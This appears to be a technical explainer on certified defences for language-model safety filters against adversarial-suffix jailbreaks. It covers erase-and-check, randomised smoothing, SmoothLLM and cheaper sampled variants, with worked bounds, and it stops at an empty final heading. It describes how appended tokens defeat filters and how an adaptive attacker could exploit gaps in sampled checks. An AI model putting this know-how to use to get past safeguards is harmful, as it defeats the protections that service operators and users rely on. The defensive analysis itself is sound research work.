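# Speed versus worst-case guarantees in certified defences for language models: what single-pass approximations give up

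## What a certified defence promises

A certified defence for a language model is a safety mechanism with a mathematical proof that no attack of a stated kind and size can defeat it. Most obtain the proof by running a safety check many times on every prompt, which makes them slow. Faster versions run the check once or a few times and lose some or all of the proof.

### Filters and adversarial prompts

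A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The harmful requests in AdvBench, a test collection used in much of this research, average about 16 tokens, and none is longer than 33. A forward pass is one run of a neural network on one input, and researchers measure how much computation a defence needs by counting forward passes.

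Many services use a safety filter, a classifier that labels each prompt harmful or safe before the model answers it. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) built two such filters in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*. For the first, they instructed Llama 2, a general-purpose chat model, to reply whether a prompt was harmful. For the second, they trained DistilBERT, a much smaller network, on examples of harmful and safe prompts. The Llama 2 filter flagged 92% of plain harmful requests from AdvBench, and the DistilBERT filter flagged all 120 requests held out of its training.

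An adversarial prompt is a harmful request with tokens added so that the filter, or the model behind it, no longer treats the request as harmful. When Kumar and colleagues ran an automated attack against the DistilBERT filter on its own, adding twelve tokens cut its detection rate from 100% to zero. The added text can be gibberish, and it can be longer than the request. Image recognition researchers usually study changes too small for a person to notice, but someone trying to misuse a chat model doesn't need to hide the added text from anyone.

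### From testing to proof

One way to judge a defence is to attack it and report how much it withstood, as researchers first did in computer vision. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, observed that other researchers had quickly shown most proposed defences to be weaker than claimed. They attributed much of this to poor testing, which often used existing attacks tuned to older defences, when the only informative test is an adaptive attack designed with knowledge of the defence.

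In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) asked whether the arms race between attacks and defences could be ended. They answered for a very small case, a network with a single hidden layer that classified handwritten digits. They proved that no attack changing each pixel by at most 0.1 could push the network's error rate above 35%. This bound is modest, but it covers future attacks of that kind as well as known ones.

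Defences for language models went through the same cycle. Some early filters looked for text to which a language model assigns very low probability, because the first machine-made additions to prompts read like noise. Later attacks got past these filters by producing natural-looking text. Kumar and colleagues say this is why they wanted a proof, and they describe their method as the first defence against adversarial prompts with a certifiable guarantee. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) also aims to close the gap between measured resilience and certified safety.

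### What the proof covers

A proof needs an exact statement of what it rules out. The threat model supplies this: it is the exact set of changes that an attacker may make to a prompt. For tokens added at the end, Kumar and colleagues write the set as

$$\mathrm{SuffixTM}(P, l) = \{\,P + \alpha \;:\; |\alpha| \le l\,\}$$

where *P* is the harmful request, *α* is any sequence of tokens and *l* is the largest number of tokens the attacker may add. Larger sets result if the attacker may place the block anywhere in the prompt, or scatter the tokens through it.

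A certificate is a proof that the defence's decision holds for every change the threat model allows. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certification methods for neural networks, separates deterministic certificates from probabilistic ones. A deterministic method never certifies an input that an allowed attack could defeat. A probabilistic method may do so, but only with a small probability that the user sets in advance, such as 0.1%. Most methods of either kind are also conservative, meaning they may fail to certify an input that no allowed attack could defeat, because their mathematics is too coarse to rule out an attack.

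A certificate applies only to attacks within its threat model. One that covers added tokens does not cover an attacker who rewords the request, translates it into a language the filter handles badly, or spreads it over several turns of a conversation. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of filters and similar safeguards, lists attacks of all these kinds. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) points out that a certificate shows only that a label will not change within some distance of the input. The label may still be wrong, or someone may already have tampered with the input, and the paper warns that users who hear "guaranteed" may assume otherwise.

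For a safety filter, this means the proof has to start from harmful requests the filter already catches, so it doesn't help catch requests that the filter misses in plain form.

### Three figures and their order

Suppose that a developer tests a defence on a fixed set of harmful prompts under a fixed threat model. Certified accuracy is the share of prompts that the defence handles correctly and for which somebody has proved this against every allowed attack. Worst-case robustness is the share that it handles correctly when the attacker makes the best allowed change, whether or not anyone has found that change. Empirical robustness is the share that it handles correctly against the particular attacks that somebody tried. They always stand in the same order:

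$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{worst-case robustness} \;\le\; \text{empirical robustness}$$

If a proof shows that the defence holds against every allowed change to a prompt, then it does hold against all of them, including the few that the testers tried. Adding this up over the prompts gives the inequality, provided the prompts and the threat model are the same throughout. A probabilistic certificate can be wrong, with the small probability already mentioned, in which case the defence does not hold against every allowed change.

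A toy filter illustrates the gaps. It gives each prompt a danger score and flags any prompt that scores above zero. Ten harmful prompts score 9, 8, 8, 7, 5, 4, 4, 2, 1 and 0. The attacker may add up to three tokens to the end of a prompt. The best possible addition lowers any score by 3 points, though nobody knows this. The testers' attacks lowered scores by only 1 point. The developer has proved that each added token can lower a score by at most 2 points, so three tokens can lower it by at most 6.

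| Figure | Score a prompt needs | Prompts that qualify | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection with no attack | above 0 | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| Empirical robustness | above 1 | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| Worst-case robustness | above 3 | 7 of 10 | 70% |
| Certified accuracy | above 6 | 4 of 10 | 40% |

Only the 70% depends on the filter alone. The 80% also depends on how good the testers were, and the 40% on how good the developer's proof was. A stronger attack would bring the 80% down towards 70%, and a sharper proof would bring the 40% up towards it. Li and colleagues describe attacks and proofs as estimates that approach the same quantity from above and below. If the developer had no proof, her guaranteed floor, meaning the rate that detection is proven not to fall below, would be zero, but the filter would still catch seven prompts out of ten under the best attack.

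In practice the gap can be far wider than in the toy example. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-Case Robustness of Large Language Models*, tested Self-reminder, a defence that adds a safety reminder to the prompt, on Llama-3-8B with 50 harmful requests. Against six attacks by people unaware of the defence, it held in 90% to 100% of cases. Against a strong attack with full access to the model and the defence, limited to 20 added tokens, it held in none. They do not conclude that such defences are useless, since most real attackers know much less than this one did. But the failure against the strong attack could not have been predicted from the first set of results alone.

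The same strong attack did much worse against three defences that alter the prompt at random before checking it. These defences held in 62% to 88% of cases, depending on the model and the defence. Chen and colleagues argue that the randomness makes successful attacks harder to find but does not remove them, so the true worst case may be well below those figures. They therefore argue for proving a lower bound as well, since the attack results give only an upper estimate.

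Certified accuracy has a statistical limit because it is measured on a sample of prompts. Kumar and colleagues report 100% certified accuracy for their defence with the DistilBERT filter, based on 120 prompts. The proof for each of those prompts is exact, but for other requests of the same type, 120 successes out of 120 are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a true rate as low as about 97.5%.

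### Why a certificate costs more than a prediction

A small classifier makes a prediction about one input in one forward pass, but a certificate covers every input in the threat model. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are about 3.5 × 10⁸⁹ ways to append 20 tokens to a request, and each further token multiplies that number by 30,000. If the attacker can scatter the 20 tokens through a 16-token request, the number is up to 7.3 billion times larger.

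Nobody can check such a set one member at a time, and sampling from it does not help much. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a system fails once in a billion random trials, so a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault. A few hundred samples are enough to estimate a system's average behaviour, but they reveal almost nothing about the single worst input, which an attacker deliberately searches for.

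Exact verification of a general neural network is not a practical alternative either. Li and colleagues note that the problem is NP-complete, so in the worst case the running time of every known method becomes impractically long as the network grows. Approximate methods are faster, but the guarantees they prove are weaker, often much weaker, than the ones that actually hold. A usable proof therefore has to exploit something more specific.

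One option is to exploit structure in the threat model. Erase-and-check, proposed by Kumar and colleagues, deletes tokens from a prompt in every allowed way and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version. It therefore tests possible deletions, which are few, instead of possible additions. Another option is randomised smoothing, which runs the model on many randomly altered copies of an input and derives a guarantee from how often the outputs agree. Chen and colleagues used a million copies.

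A third option is to build the network so that a limited change to the input can move the output only by a limited amount, as Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) do in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*. A single forward pass then gives the margin between the answer's score and the next-highest score, which determines how large an input change is guaranteed not to alter the answer. The developer of the toy filter used the same argument when she capped the damage per token. However, Lai and colleagues classify images, where a change can be numerically small in a way that adding 20 tokens to a 16-token request is not.

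### Three separate costs

People who call a certified defence "expensive" may mean any of three things, and fixing one may not fix the others.

Latency is the delay that the user experiences, which Wang and colleagues measure as the average response time with the safeguard minus the average without it. Total computation is the sum of all the forward passes, wherever and whenever they run, and it determines how much hardware the service has to pay for. Many checks can run in parallel, as Cullen and colleagues point out for randomised smoothing, which reduces latency but not total computation. For example, 21 filter runs of 10 milliseconds each add 210 milliseconds to the response if they run one after another, but about 10 if they run at the same time on 21 processors.

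Some computation also happens outside the user's request. Chen and colleagues assign their million runs to the developer, who certifies the defence before release. They write that a user's request then needs only a small fixed number of runs.

The remaining cost is the share of safe prompts that the defence wrongly rejects, and no amount of hardware reduces it. It tends to rise with the number of checks. If a defence rejects a prompt on a single alarm, and the filter raises a false alarm on a safe text with probability *q*, then *k* independent checks reject a safe prompt with probability

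$$1 - (1 - q)^k$$

With *q* at 0.1%, 21 checks reject about 2% of safe prompts and 500 checks reject about 39%. The versions of one prompt share most of their words, so real checks are not independent and the true increase is usually smaller. Kumar and colleagues did find an increase with the Llama 2 filter, whose accuracy on safe prompts fell as the number of checked versions grew. They largely avoided it with DistilBERT by including shortened safe prompts in its training. When they raised the number of scattered tokens that the defence could handle from zero to six, the time per safe prompt rose from 0.01 to 28.11 seconds on one graphics processor, while accuracy on safe prompts fell only from 100% to 99.2%.

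A certified accuracy means very little without this third figure, because a filter that rejects everything has a certified accuracy of 100% on harmful prompts. Too much protection is also undesirable, because added words sometimes change what a request means. Chen and colleagues give the example of a harmful question followed by an instruction not to answer it. A defence that certifiably ignores endings of any length will reject that prompt too.

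Running fewer checks reduces total computation and, unless the checks already ran in parallel, latency. If a single alarm is enough to reject a prompt, running fewer checks can also reduce the number of safe prompts wrongly rejected, and cannot increase it. But the proof relied on the omitted checks. When a defence makes fewer runs, or only one, its guarantee may cover only shorter additions, hold only with some probability or on average, or disappear entirely.

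## How many samples randomised smoothing needs

With randomised smoothing, the developer chooses how many altered copies to check, and that number limits what she can prove. Erase-and-check, by contrast, has to test every allowed deletion.

### How masking gives a guarantee

The simplest version for text masks each token of a prompt *x* independently with probability *b*, replacing it with a blank marker, and runs the filter on the result. It repeats this with fresh random choices. The vote share *p*(*x*) is the probability that the filter flags a random masked copy of *x*. The smoothed filter rejects the prompt if *p*(*x*) is above a threshold, which is one half in a majority vote.

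Suppose that an attacker replaces *r* tokens of a harmful prompt *x* and obtains *x′*. Apply the same random mask to both prompts. With probability *b*ʳ the mask hides all the changed tokens, so the two masked copies are identical and the filter must treat them alike. The remaining masks have a total probability of 1 − *b*ʳ. In the worst case, the filter flags every one of those copies of *x* and none of those copies of *x′*. Therefore

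$$p(x') \;\ge\; p(x) - (1 - b^{\,r})$$

The certified radius is the largest *r* for which the right-hand side stays above the threshold. The argument does not depend on how the filter works, so it also applies to a commercial model that the developer can reach only through its interface.

### Why one copy proves almost nothing

For a 16-token request, the developer could run the filter on all 65,536 masked versions and compute the vote share exactly, but each additional token doubles that number. In practice, she draws *n* masked versions at random and calculates a lower bound on the vote share, accepting a small probability *a* that the bound is wrong.

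Suppose the filter flags all *n* copies. If the true share were *p*, this would happen with probability *p*ⁿ. She can rule out any *p* for which that probability is below *a*, which leaves

$$p(x) \;\ge\; a^{1/n}$$

This is the unanimous case of the Clopper–Pearson bound, the standard exact method for estimating a proportion. At *a* = 0.001, the bound is 0.001 for one copy, 0.501 for 10, 0.933 for 100 and 0.993 for 1,000. After a single flagged copy, the developer cannot rule out that the filter misses 99.9% of the other masked copies of that prompt. Establishing a majority takes at least ten unanimous copies, even if no attacker has touched the prompt.

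Guarding against an attacker takes more samples because, with *b* = 0.9 and a majority vote, the lower bound has to exceed 0.5 + (1 − 0.9ʳ).

| Changed tokens | Vote share needed | Unanimous copies needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 0.500 | 10 |
| 1 | above 0.600 | 14 |
| 2 | above 0.690 | 19 |
| 3 | above 0.771 | 27 |
| 4 | above 0.844 | 41 |
| 5 | above 0.910 | 73 |
| 6 | above 0.969 | 217 |
| 7 | above 1.022 | impossible |

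In this setting, 217 unanimous copies certify as many tokens as a million would. If one copy disagrees, certifying five tokens takes 98 copies instead of 73. A filter that flags 95% of all possible masked copies can never certify six tokens, however many it samples, because six tokens require 96.9% (see the table).

### Short requests and low thresholds

Masking 90% of the tokens in a 16-token request leaves fewer than two visible on average, and about 19% of the masked copies are completely blank. A filter can hardly give every copy the same label unless it flags nearly everything.

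Chen and colleagues put this limit into numbers. They consider the smallest set of tokens whose removal leaves nothing harmful in the request, and call its size *K*. The mask hides the whole set with probability *b*ᴷ. A filter that judges by meaning does not flag those copies, so its vote share is at most 1 − *b*ᴷ. Putting this into the masking bound shows that after *r* changed tokens the guaranteed share is at most

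$$b^{\,r} - b^{\,K}$$

Chen and colleagues estimated *K* by hand for 50 AdvBench requests, and their figures imply an average of about three. With *K* = 3 and one changed token, the expression is at most 0.385 at any masking rate, so a majority vote cannot certify even that one change, no matter how many copies the developer draws. Certifying it would require a *K* of at least five.

One option is to lower the threshold. Chen and colleagues set theirs at 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, so the smoothed filter rejects a prompt if it flags more than about one in 22,000 masked copies. They also mask only 10% of the tokens, which leaves most requests readable. They chose the threshold by checking ordinary chat prompts, and say this check is not an independent estimate of how often the filter would reject safe prompts in general. A developer with different traffic would have to measure that rate again.

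### The knapsack bound

Chen and colleagues show that the masking bound cannot be improved using the vote share alone, and they extend the result to other kinds of random change. They do this by rewriting the problem as a knapsack problem, in which one chooses items by weight and value.

Each possible altered copy is an item whose weight is the probability of drawing it from the original prompt and whose value is the probability of drawing it from the attacked prompt. The developer knows the total weight of the copies that the filter flags, which is the vote share, but not which copies they are. The worst case is therefore the set of copies with that total weight and the smallest total value. If she allows fractions of an item, she can find it exactly by sorting the items by value per unit of weight and taking the lowest first until she reaches the known total weight.

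With masking, any copy that still shows one of the replaced original tokens has a value of zero, because masking the attacked prompt cannot produce it. These copies have a total weight of 1 − *b*ʳ and go in first. The remaining weight must come from copies that hide every changed token. Their value equals their weight, so the total value is *p*(*x*) − (1 − *b*ʳ), as before.

The knapsack solution also describes a possible filter, one that flags only the copies in the knapsack. This filter would have the same vote share as the developer's own, and under attack its share would fall to the bound. The developer cannot distinguish the two filters by their votes, so no valid method can guarantee more from the votes alone. A stronger guarantee requires further knowledge of the filter, such as a limit on how sharply its score can change. Chen and colleagues also show that the bound can be tightened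 when the filter is known to give only yes-or-no answers, but they did not use this refinement in their reported certificates.

The same method covers a defence that replaces tokens with random ones instead of masking them. For an equal vote share and the usual noise levels, random replacement never certifies less than masking, and the difference shrinks towards zero as the vocabulary grows, becoming negligible at tens of thousands of tokens. For a GPT-4o filter on AdvBench, the average certified radius was 2.02 changed tokens with random replacement and 2.00 with masking. Weaker filters certified less, down to about one token for Vicuna-7B, a small open model. The guarantee for short requests is small mostly because an attacker can remove the harmful meaning itself by changing a few tokens. The hand estimates of *K* put this limit at 2.12 tokens on average.

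Longer prompts raise the limit on what can be certified, but smoothing stays well below it. When Chen and colleagues repeated each request five times, the hand-estimated limit rose to 14.60 tokens, while a Llama-3-8B filter with 25% random replacement certified 6.62. Most of the gap arose because the noise treats every token alike and therefore often replaces the words that reveal the harm.

Their best-known figure for suffixes, an average radius of 6.41 tokens, comes from the Llama-3-8B filter, not GPT-4o. The defence kept the first ten tokens of the request fixed, added 20 repetitions of a padding string, and applied random replacement to everything after the fixed part. The 6.41 counts replaced tokens within that region, so it does not guarantee protection against any six tokens appended to an ordinary prompt. The radius grows with the noise, from 3.72 tokens at 10% replacement to 11.47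 at 50%, and becomes infinite at 100%. At 100%, every token after the tenth is replaced, so neither the attacker's text nor the rest of the user's request has any effect.

### Copies for the proof and copies for the user

Chen and colleagues use a million copies of each prompt and have 99% confidence in each certificate separately. Over 50 prompts, the expected number of false certificates could be as high as 0.5.

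They also recalculated the radius for 10,000 copies, a hundredth as many, assuming the observed shares stayed the same. Across six representative configurations, the average radius for masking fell by about 15%, from 1.64 to 1.39 tokens. The threshold had a much larger effect. Raising it to 0.1 or 0.5 reduced the average radius to zero, as the expression with *K* would suggest for a masking rate of 10%.

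The low threshold is a problem in deployment, because a certificate at 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ guarantees only that the filter will flag at least that share of the copies of the attacked prompt. A service that checks ten copies per request is guaranteed about a 0.05% chance that any will be flagged. Raising this to 99% would take about 100,000 copies per request. The actual chance may be much higher, since most attacks are not the worst case, but that is an empirical claim. A developer who computes the certificate once, before release, and then checks a handful of copies per request keeps a useful guarantee only if the certified share is large, and for short requests it is not.

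### SmoothLLM and its assumption

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) needs far fewer copies because its guarantee rests on an assumption about attacks. The defence randomly changes characters in each copy, runs the language model itself on the altered copies, checks which answers comply with a harmful request, and returns an answer that agrees with the majority. Robey, Wong and colleagues had noticed that machine-made suffixes are fragile. Inserting random characters equal to 10% of the suffix's length, or changing one continuous stretch of that length, cut the attack success rate to below 1%.

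Their guarantee turns this observation into an assumption. A suffix is *k*-unstable if the attack fails whenever at least *k* of its characters change. Suppose a prompt has *m* characters, of which *s* belong to the suffix, and the defence changes *M* of them at random. The attack can then survive in a copy only if fewer than *k* of the changes land in the suffix. Subtracting the probability of that from one gives a lower bound on *α*, the chance that one copy defeats the attack:

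$$\alpha \;\ge\; 1 - \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \frac{\binom{M}{i}\binom{m-M}{s-i}}{\binom{m}{s}}$$

The probability that a majority of *N* copies defeats the attack follows from the binomial distribution.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, measured how often attacks on two 7-billion-parameter models still succeeded as they changed more characters. The success rate fell roughly exponentially but did not drop to zero. For machine-made suffixes against Llama 2, with scattered character changes, their fitted curve levels off at 1.3%. They therefore replaced the assumption that an attack always fails after *k* or more changes with a weaker one, (*k*, *ε*)-unstable, under which it still succeeds with probability at most *ε*. This multiplies the bound on *α* by 1 − *ε*.

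In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's worked example, the prompt has 240 characters (including a 100-character suffix), the defence changes 24 of them, *k* is 6 and *ε* is 0.05. Each copy then defeats the attack with probability at least 0.929. They recommend ten copies to guarantee a 95% success rate, though by their formula three copies guarantee 98.6%. The original assumption is too optimistic, not overly conservative as they describe it, because setting *ε* to zero raises the guaranteed rate per copy from 0.929 to 0.978.

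The new version reflects known attacks more accurately, but it still doesn't cover unknown ones. The developer estimates *ε* from attacks she has measured, and the threat model excludes an attacker who adapts to the random changes. If someone found a suffix that survived 60% of such changes, the guaranteed rate per copy would drop to 0.39. Extra copies would then lower the guarantee, because the majority would be more likely to be wrong. Chen and colleagues applied their bound to a safety filter with SmoothLLM's character changes, without assuming anything about fragility. In their suffix setting, they certified an average of 5.26 changed characters, compared with the 100 characters in the worked example's suffix.

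### Cheaper and restructured sampling

Several newer methods try to reduce the number of copies, use less compute per copy, or prove more from the same votes. The largest claimed saving is for models that answer questions about images. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, add random noise to the image, leave the text prompt unchanged, and use a second model to judge whether each answer is harmful. They argue that certificates of this kind, which usually take 10,000 to 100,000 copies, can be computed with two to three orders of magnitude fewer, with minimal loss.

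How much of the certified radius is lost by using fewer copies depends on the vote share. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation *σ*, the radius is *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and *p* is the lower bound on the share. If all copies agree and *a* is 0.001, then 100,000 copies certify a radius of 3.81*σ*, 1,000 certify 2.46*σ* and 100 certify 1.50*σ*. Going from 100,000 copies to 1,000 therefore loses about 35% of the radius, and going to 100 loses about 60%. If the observed share is 90%, going from 100,000 copies to 1,000 loses only about 13%. Using fewer copies gives the same kind of guarantee with a smaller radius, and the loss is largest for the inputs on which the model was most reliable.

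The method also adds an assumption about the judge. Seferis and colleagues prove that a developer may ignore the judge's errors if it mislabels harmful and harmless answers at the same rate, and that rate is below one half. A judge that misses 10% of harmful answers and makes no other mistakes would turn a true harmless share of 50% into a measured 55%. The developer would then certify a prompt for which harmless answers are not a majority. The noise applies only to the image, so the method offers no protection against changed words.

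*Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing*, presented at ICML 2026, applies continuous noise to text. The method selects a random subset of tokens and adds normally distributed noise to their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens in the model. Its certificate depends on how many tokens the attacker changes and how far those changes move the embeddings. This is more precise than counting tokens, because swapping a word for a near-synonym counts for less than swapping it for an unrelated word. But an attacker who can choose any token can move the embeddings a long way, so the extra precision helps only if the threat model limits how far they can move. To handle suffixes, the method pads prompts with dummy tokens and treats an addition as a replacement, which restricts the guarantee to a fixed total length. The method is designed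 to give a finer certificate, and the paper does not claim that it needs fewer copies.

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,000 copies per input and makes them quickly. A language model first shortens the text to its most important words. The method then swaps random words for synonyms from a dictionary instead of asking a language model to fill the gaps, groups the resulting copies by meaning, and counts votes only in the largest group. Wang, Jin and colleagues estimate that this is about 6.8 times as fast as SelfDenoise, an earlier method that has a language model rewrite every copy. With GPT-3.5 as the classifier, the average certified radius was 1.58 words for film reviews and 3.51 for news articles, slightly more than with SelfDenoise. They accept a 5% chance of error, whereas many other studies use 0.1%.

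The speed comes with several new assumptions. In the masking proof, copies that hide all the changed words are identical. A synonym for the attacker's word may differ from any synonym for the original, so this step is no longer guaranteed. CluCERT's bound also multiplies the possible shift in votes by a stability factor between zero and one. Using a value below one assumes that the classifier will change its answer less often than the worst case allows. The theorem on grouping assumes that discarding the smaller groups moves votes towards the correct answer, which an attacker might be able to prevent. The radius counts words in the shortened text, but a changed word in the original may alter which words survive the shortening. CluCERT's figures are therefore useful for comparing classifiers on ordinary text, but they are weaker evidence of robustness to a determined attacker than a masking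 certificate of the same size.

Certified Semantic Smoothing has the largest claimed guarantee for text. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* describes how the defence shows the model copies of the prompt that keep all the system's instructions but only a random subset of the user's tokens. Its developers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to cope with the gaps. They used 100,000 copies for certification and reported an average radius of 14.6 tokens against one suffix attack, with 70% of the tokens visible. They give a response time of 1.95 seconds, compared with 0.85 seconds for the undefended model. That time presumably covers far fewer than 100,000 copies, and another table in the paper gives 98 milliseconds for the same setting.

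The certificate has a more serious problem. Let *ρ* be the probability that the visible subset contains none of the *r* changed tokens. The proof requires the gap between the harmful and safe vote shares to exceed 2(1 − *ρ*), but the theorem and the algorithm use 1 − 2*ρ*, which is smaller by one. With one changed token, the proof requires a gap above 1.4 when 70% of the tokens are visible (*ρ* = 0.3) and above 1 when 50% are visible (*ρ* = 0.5). The gap cannot exceed 1, so by the paper's own proof, neither setting certifies a single changed token.

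Even under the incorrect condition, 100,000 unanimous copies with 70% of the tokens visible give a radius of at most seven, about half the reported 14.6. The correct condition does give a guarantee when very few of the tokens are visible. At 10% visible, it allows up to six changed tokens, the same limit as in the masking example with *b* = 0.9, whereas the paper reports a median of 28. At that setting, the model scored 34.2% on MMLU, a general knowledge test, compared with 67.9% when 70% of the tokens were visible.

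## Checking only some of the shortened prompts

Erase-and-check shortens an attacked prompt in every allowed way, so one version is always the original request without the attacker's tokens. If the filter flags the original request, erase-and-check is guaranteed to flag the attacked prompt too. Kumar and colleagues proposed three faster variants, RandEC, GreedyEC and GradEC, for services that can do without this guarantee.

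The numbers below assume a 15-token request, which is about the AdvBench average with DistilBERT's tokenizer, followed by a 20-token suffix. The erase length is the largest number of tokens that erase-and-check deletes. With an erase length of 20, the full check for suffixes takes 21 filter runs, one on the whole prompt and one on each of the 20 shortened versions, which lack the last token, the last two tokens, and so on up to the last 20.

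### The three algorithms

RandEC runs the filter on the whole prompt and on a random sample of the shortened versions, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. With a sampling share of 30%, the filter runs seven times, once on the whole prompt and once on each of six of the 20 shortened versions. RandEC needs only a yes-or-no label from the filter, so it works with a commercial model.

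GreedyEC also needs the filter's scores. The DistilBERT filter gives each text a harmful score and a safe score, and flags the text if the harmful score is higher. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Run the filter on the whole prompt and reject the prompt if the filter flags it.
2. Delete each token in turn, putting it back before deleting the next, and score every resulting text.
3. Keep the text with the highest harmful score, and reject the prompt if the filter flags that text.
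4. Otherwise, repeat steps 2 and 3 on the text just kept. Accept the prompt if the filter has flagged nothing after a fixed number of iterations.

Nine iterations of GreedyEC on the 35-token prompt take up to 280 filter runs, 13 times as many as the full suffix check, so GreedyEC saves computation only against broader threat models. If the attacker may insert one block of up to 20 tokens anywhere, the full check has to try deleting every block of up to that length, which takes 511 filter runs. If the attacker may scatter the tokens, it has to try every combination of up to 20 tokens, which takes about 29 billion. GreedyEC is the same algorithm in all three cases, so the developer doesn't have to know where the attacker will put the tokens.

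GradEC treats the choice of deletions as an optimisation problem. It gives each token a mask value between 0 (deleted) and 1 (kept), and multiplies the token's embedding by that value. Gradient descent, the method that developers use to train neural networks, then adjusts the mask values to make the filter's output more harmful:

$$\min_{m \in [0,1]^n} \; \mathrm{Loss}\big(\mathrm{filter}(m \odot \mathrm{embeddings}(P)),\ \text{harmful}\big)$$

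A text cannot contain half a token, so after each step GradEC rounds every value to 0 or 1, replaces the deleted tokens with padding and runs the filter on the result. It rejects the prompt as soon as the filter flags one of these texts. The developer needs access to the filter's internals to compute the gradients.

### Results on suffixes of up to 20 tokens

Kumar and colleagues tested the variants with the automated attack that had cut the DistilBERT filter's own detection rate to zero. The times are averages per prompt on one NVIDIA A100 graphics processor, and the run counts are for the 35-token example.

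| Variant | Setting | Attacked prompts detected | Time per prompt | Most filter runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RandEC | 30% of shortened versions | above 90% | under 0.03 s | 7 |
| GreedyEC | 9 iterations | above 94% | under 0.06 s | 280 |
| GradEC | 100 iterations | 76% | under 0.4 s | about 200, plus 100 gradient computations |

If these tests used the same 120 held-out requests as the other DistilBERT experiments, the standard error is about 2.8 percentage points at a detection rate of 90% and 2.2 at 94%. The results therefore don't establish that GreedyEC detects more than RandEC, but GradEC clearly detects less than either.

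The time savings are small in absolute terms. If seven runs take under 0.03 seconds and time grows in proportion to the number of runs, the full 21 take under 0.09 seconds, so RandEC saves at most about 0.06 seconds per prompt. On hardware that can run all 21 checks at once, RandEC saves computation but almost no time. GreedyEC would be slower than the full suffix check on such hardware, because its iterations must run one after another. GradEC also runs its 100 iterations in order. Its limit of 0.4 seconds is no better than the 0.30 seconds that Kumar and colleagues measured for the full check against one inserted block at the same erase length, although they timed that check on safe prompts, which are shorter.

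RandEC saves more time when each filter run is slow. The full suffix check took up to 20 times as long with the Llama 2 filter as with DistilBERT.

RandEC raises no more false alarms than the full method, which labelled at least 98% of safe prompts correctly. GreedyEC misclassified under 4% of safe prompts. It searches for the deletions that make a prompt look most harmful, and nine deletions leave only about five tokens of an average safe prompt, so some extra false alarms are likely.

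Since RandEC runs only some of the full method's checks, it cannot catch an attack that the full method misses. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports results for full erase-and-check with an erase length of 20 and Llama Guard, a ready-made safety classifier, as the filter. The success rates of four kinds of attack ranged from 0% to 25%. Some reworded the request or used hand-written prompts, and deleting 20 tokens does not undo such changes.

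### What RandEC can still prove

Suppose an attacker adds a suffix of between one and 20 tokens. Exactly one of the 20 shortened versions lacks all the added tokens and nothing else. RandEC includes this decisive version with probability equal to the sampling share *s*. If the sample includes it, the filter sees the plain request. Therefore

$$\Pr[\text{RandEC flags } P + \alpha] \;\ge\; s \times \Pr[\text{filter flags } P]$$

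With *s* = 0.3, the guaranteed floor is 30% for the DistilBERT filter, which caught all 120 test requests, and 27.6% for the Llama 2 filter, which caught 92%. These floors hold for every suffix of up to 20 tokens, provided the attacker cannot predict the sample. For longer suffixes, the floor is zero. If the attacker adds nothing, the floor is the filter's full accuracy, because RandEC always checks the whole prompt.

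Kumar and colleagues state that RandEC has no certified safety guarantee because it does not check all the shortened versions of a prompt. They define a certificate as a guarantee that the defence is at least as likely to flag an attacked prompt as the filter is to flag the plain request. They allow the filter to be random, as the Llama 2 one is, so a guarantee that holds only with some probability would still qualify. RandEC falls short because its floor of 30% is less than a third of the filter's accuracy, and in the worst case it misses seven attacked prompts out of ten. That floor is still proven, and a developer can compare it with the floors of other defences.

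The floor is proportional to the number of shortened versions checked, so each one that RandEC skips lowers the floor by five percentage points. Choosing the six versions more cleverly would not raise it. The 20 versions' chances of being checked add up to six, so at least one version has a chance of 30% or less, and the attacker can choose the suffix length that makes that version the decisive one. Under a broader threat model, where the attacker may insert the block anywhere, there are 510 shortened versions, and the floor with six checks drops to about 1.2%.

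### Why measured detection is three times the floor

The floor is calculated as if the filter flagged only the decisive version. In practice, the filter also flags versions close to the original request. A version that still contains two of the 20 added tokens is almost the plain request, and those two tokens may not be enough to hide it. The chance that a sample of six includes at least one flagged version rises quickly with the number of flagged versions.

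| Shortened versions that the filter flags, out of 20 | Chance that RandEC catches the prompt |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 52% |
| 3 | 68% |
| 4 | 79% |
| 5 | 87% |
| 6 | 92% |

The filter must have flagged at least five or six of the 20 versions on average to reach the measured 90% on 20-token suffixes. This fits Kumar and colleagues' finding that the attack needed 12 tokens to reduce detection to zero when the filter was used alone.

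The attack in these tests used knowledge of the filter, but it only had to make the filter misclassify the whole prompt. An adaptive attack on RandEC would also try to make it misclassify the shortened versions. If the attack succeeded with every version except the decisive one, detection would fall to 30%. That would be much harder than fooling the filter once, because one version contains only a single added token, and that token alone would have to hide the request. RandEC's true worst-case detection rate with this filter may therefore be well above 30%, but the tests cannot show how far above.

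A developer could prove part of the difference. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, she can run the filter 30,000 times before release, each time on a test request followed by a different single token. If the filter flags all of them, then at least two versions of any longer attack on that request will trigger it, and the floor for the request rises from 30% to 52%. Repeating this for every pair of tokens would take 900 million runs per request.

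### Repeated attempts

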